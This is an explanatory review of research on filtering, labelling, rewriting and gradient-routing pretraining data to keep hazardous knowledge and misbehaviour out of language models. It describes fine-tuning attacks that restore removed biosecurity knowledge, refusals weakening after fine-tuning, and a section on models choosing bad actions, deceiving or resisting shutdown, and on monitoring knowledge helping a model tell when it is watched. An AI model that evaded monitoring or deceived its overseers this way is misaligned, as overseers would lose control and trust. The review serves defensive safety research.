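In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld skills from the largest models in these studies, which had up to 7 billion parameters. In one case, they cut the share of training documents about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of its usual level. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. On a set of Rust tasks, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's.

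Their experiments with chess suggest why filtering has more effect on larger models. They trained models to predict moves but withheld the training signal whenever a king was in check, much as token loss masking does. They then compared the odds that a model would choose a legal reply over one that left the king in danger:

odds without the signal = τ ÷ (1 + τ) × odds with the signal

Here τ is how much a model learns about check from the rest of the training data, relative to what the withheld signal would have added. Early in training τ was about 0.15, so the odds were 13% of those of a normally trained model. As the models got better at predicting other moves, τ fell to about 0.015 and the odds to 1.5%. The filtered model kept improving at chess but fell further behind on this skill, and larger models fall even further behind.

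A model can also learn part of a subject that the filter removed completely. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurred. When shown a check for the first time, these models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normal models. They were less good at distinguishing legal moves from those the check had made illegal. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped legality, the largest of these models preferred the legal move in both positions 78% of the time, compared with at least 93% for normal models. A model may thus learn much of a missing subject from the rest of its data but apply the subject's rules less reliably.

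A few examples from one part of the missing subject did not help with another part. When the smallest of these models trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, the probability it gave to legal moves in those positions rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, though training on blocks raised it to 89%. This was a chess skill in a very small model, so the result is only a hint about refusals. But it is a reason to check whether refusal examples drawn from ordinary health questions would carry over to, say, questions about surgical technique.

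There is less evidence on dangerous subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether Rathi and Radford's findings apply to models of biology. It tests filtering on models that predict protein sequences, which take no requests and so cannot refuse any. *Bergson* (2026) examines which tokens teach a model about biosecurity. It takes a 7-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on heavily filtered data, and trains it further on text about the subject that had been filtered out. Leaving out the tokens that an attribution method rated most influential raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. Rathi and Radford's filter selects tokens by topic, and they acknowledge that some influential tokens may not look medical.

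*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) identifies a further difficulty with dual-use fields such as biology, where hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal chains. If a developer removed only the hazardous passages from the training data, most of their words would still be familiar from harmless passages, as with toxic language. The model would then lack the unfamiliar vocabulary that seems to have made medical questions easy to refuse. If the developer also removed the shared vocabulary, hazardous questions would contain unfamiliar words again, but the model would be ignorant of the harmless science and would probably refuse questions about it too.

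## What should be removed from training data, and what kept or labelled?

Suppose a developer finds a harmful document in the pretraining data, such as a web page that explains how to make a poison. The developer can delete it, rewrite it, label it as harmful, or store what the model learns from it in a part of the network that can later be removed.

| What the developer does with the page | Can the model learn how to make the poison? | Can it learn that people condemn poisoning? |
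|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | Only from pages the filter missed | Only from other pages |
| Rewrites it as a warning | Depends on how much detail survives | Yes |
| Keeps it with a label | Yes | Partly, since a label gives no reasons |
| Confines it to a removable part | Yes, until the developer removes that part | Only from other pages |

A model needs the first kind of knowledge to help a poisoner, while the second kind may help it refuse.

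### Deleting the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and filtered the training data to remove biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. They tested the models for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. The questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

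Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "strong" filter deleted everything flagged. The "weak" filter also deleted everything flagged in the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This cut the share deleted from that last portion from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

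The filtered models scored close to chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are less reliable, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. General abilities barely changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the removed subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its activations become scrambled on dangerous subjects. It soon failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

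The 300 million tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use a scientific summary supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology in place of the deleted facts. This often raised their scores, perhaps because the false papers made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

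None of these models had any chat training, so the experiment measured what they knew and not what they would refuse.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained theirs until it got half of the biology questions right, so this is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge.

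### What the filter's makers have to know

A data filter is itself a classifier, so its developers need examples of what it should reject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract the blocked terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats, and trained their second-stage classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Developers who want to keep knowledge of a harm out of a model therefore need that knowledge themselves, and have to gather dangerous text to build the filter. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

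Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their filters on, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training answered questions about weapons, and the ordinary version answered harmless questions about chemistry and biology. One of their six methods used a "canary" model trained on harmful documents. This method classified a page as harmful if the canary model predicted the text much better than an ordinary model did.

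A good score on the synthetic documents did not guarantee a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, had the best F1, 96 out of 100, against 94 for a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. In the pretraining experiments, the small model was a useful filter on its own, but when Chen and colleagues added the rule-based classifier as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt without labelled examples.

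Filters also delete a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

### Labelling toxic text

Labelling avoids the loss of knowledge altogether. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored passages of pretraining text for toxicity and put labels in front of many of the most and least toxic ones. One version used a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other used a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

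In one experiment, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters wrote 25 continuations per prompt for many prompts. When the prompt began with a label for non-toxic text, the probability of at least one toxic continuation was 61% lower than for an ordinary model. Replacing toxic passages in the training data with harmless ones lowered it by only 17%.

Most of the benefit depended on having the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. The labelled model had learned to distinguish the two kinds of text, but it still needed an instruction about which kind to write. Someone who controlled the whole prompt could presumably ask for the toxic kind.

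The models trained with sentence labels also became about 1.3% better at recognising offensive text, whereas strict filtering had weakened recognition in other experiments. The gain is small, but it suggests that a developer can reduce toxic output without making the model worse at detecting toxicity.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful, using classifiers trained on examples that a larger language model had labelled. They then treated the pages in several ways:

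- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the dangers. A caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other refuses and gives a reason.
- The language model also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
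- In unsafe pages that stayed in the data, a special harmfulness tag appeared at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length.

The tag is also useful after training. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

To measure what each step added, Maini and colleagues gave the models chat and refusal training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered afterwards.

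| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with the harmfulness tag | About 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model five points more likely to answer harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But the difference is fairly small, and it appeared after fine-tuning on mathematics. Before that, the models trained on ordinary web text and those trained on the full safety data both refused nearly everything. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well refusals survive later fine-tuning, and a model with little knowledge of harm may still be able to learn to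 refuse.

The later steps had larger effects, but each was added to the previous ones, so the table doesn't show what the moral articles would achieve alone. The refusal dialogues also amount to refusal training at an earlier stage, with many negative examples. The timing of the tag mattered too, since the model answered about 30% of harmful requests when Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning.

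They tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no extra refusals, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the published models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several example answers could also still draw harmful responses from the filtered models.

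### Instructions for harm and reasons against it

A developer who wants a model to recognise harmful requests but be incapable of helping with them would remove text that teaches people how to do harm, such as a laboratory protocol for making a virus more infectious. The developer would keep text that describes a harm and why it is wrong, such as a survivor's account of a gas attack or a treaty banning biological weapons.

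*Safety Pretraining* comes closest to this design, because it replaced harmful pages with explanations of the harm. But the rewriting was meant to preserve factual information, so some of the instructions may have survived. Maini and colleagues tested whether their models would comply with harmful requests, but not whether the models had lost the knowledge to do so. Many of the harms the paper covered, such as harassment and discrimination, require little technical knowledge.

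*Deep Ignorance* may have come close, unintentionally, to removing technical detail while keeping condemnation of biological weapons. Its filter looked for technical terms, so it would delete a virology paper but keep a newspaper editorial that condemned germ warfare in plain language. It would also delete a detailed history of a weapons programme that named two blocked techniques. The filtered models were therefore probably still trained on text condemning biological weapons, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether this helped the models refuse harmful requests.

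Rathi and Radford tested refusal after filtering, but they filtered out medical knowledge, and medicine is not something people condemn. None of these experiments removed the instructions for a harm, kept the reasons against it and then measured refusals. A direct test would compare a model trained without the instructions with one trained without either the instructions or the reasons. Both models would need the same refusal training on other harms before researchers asked them about the filtered one.

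### Confining knowledge to a removable part

During training, a model predicts text, and the training algorithm uses the errors to calculate a gradient, which determines a small change to each parameter. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these changes so that text on a chosen subject alters only certain parameters. If the developer later sets those parameters to zero, the model loses much of what it learned about the subject.

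In an early experiment, *Gradient Routing* (2024) labelled only 20 tokens related to virology and reserved a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model for them. After that part was removed and the model had some retraining on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on biology papers related to biological threats, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web pages. The gap remained when the 20 tokens were excluded from the measurement, so the removal affected more of the subject than the labelled words.

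Shilov and colleagues developed a version that tolerates labelling errors better. Text labelled as being on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters. Those parameters are switched off when the model trains on text labelled as harmless. Text whose label is uncertain can change all the parameters, but once the reserved ones have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those. By contrast, if a data filter misses a document, the whole model can learn from it.

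They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered text. Training it took about 6% more computation. An attacker would need 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost ability, the same number as for a model trained on text from a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For a finished model treated with an unlearning method, 13 million tokens were enough.

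*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run provides 16 versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could use a version with the virology module, while the public used one without it.

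GRAM with a module removed performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed subject. Filtering would have taken five times as much training computation to produce five of the versions. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed the subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did.

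These results measure how well the models predicted text, not what they could help a user do. Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge using only about half a million tokens for each subject, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They did not test refusals. With GRAM, a developer could train the model to refuse requests while the virology module was in place, then remove the module. The model could use its virology knowledge while learning from the refusal examples, but it might no longer recognise similar requests once the module was gone.

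### Text about AI misbehaviour

Pretraining data also contains stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). For one version, they removed most text about AI from the data. For two others, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

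The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, divided into two sets. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
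| Documents about good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of good behaviour helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. Tice and colleagues think the model trained without that text may not have known what was at stake in the scenarios. But in many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they describe what to avoid as well as what to do, much like a refusal with a reason.

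The advantage remained after post-training. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. The version trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the finding that adding 4chan posts made toxicity easier to suppress. But choosing between two written options is very different from working as an AI agent, and the added documents lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

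Adding good examples also depends less on starting early than filtering does. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final model made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they were included throughout. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical data loses much of its effect if it starts late.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some technical text about AI. A detailed description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, might help the model work out when it is being watched. They would remove practical details that could help a model misbehave, but keep or reframe most discussion of misbehaviour.

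### Filtering when models can search and reason

After publishing its encouraging results, Anthropic appears to have become more sceptical about filtering as protection against chemical and biological weapons. An employee who works on preventing misuse wrote that deleting only text directly about weapons had relatively little effect. The employee added that a broad filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists, and expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools.

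A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that outsiders needed more detail to judge this, such as how the filter worked and whether harmless biology had replaced the deleted text. Such replacements had helped preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The co-author also suggested training a second version of the model on the deleted text for registered specialists, since most users don't need advanced virology. GRAM would provide something similar from a single training run.

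A more basic objection is that if a model can search for the missing facts, the developer needs another safeguard to stop it from using them, which might make filtering unnecessary if it worked every time. No safeguard does, and filtering can help it work. In a discussion of GRAM following a post by Roland and colleagues, one participant argued that a filtered model would need to read a great deal of virology before it could help with a weapon. The developer of a closed model could monitor that reading and intervene. O'Brien and colleagues add that if dangerous facts are easy to find by searching, a person could find them without the model. However, the model could still add to the danger if the hard part is combining the facts, which a capable model might do much better than the person.

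The argument about monitoring does not apply to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. O'Brien, whose paper argued for filtering the training data of such models, has since warned that filtering alone is not enough and that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He wants developers to invest in methods that also prevent a model from reasoning about the removed subject.

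A capable model might also work out the missing facts, as the chess models partly did with checks they had never seen. In the experiments on size, removal had a greater effect on larger models, which seems to be evidence against this. But those models had at most a few billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not what they could work out through long reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about a much larger model with a search engine and hours to work on a problem.

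### What developers say they filter

Developers publish few details about how they filter training data. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of research but were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, no major developer had explained how its filter worked, how much text it removed or what effect it had.

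Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give little detail about what was removed from training data. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods of cleaning and filtering data, but does not specify which subjects the classifiers removed. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

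The general version therefore has all the knowledge in the restricted one, whatever Anthropic filtered out, and safeguards added later have to keep users from reaching that knowledge. Anthropic has tested GRAM only in research. Its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" but says GRAM is not part of any production model and may never be.

Safeguards outside the model are also easier to change. To let Fable 5 answer more harmless biology questions, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it over several weeks. If the company had deleted too much biology before pretraining, it would have had to teach the model the missing science.
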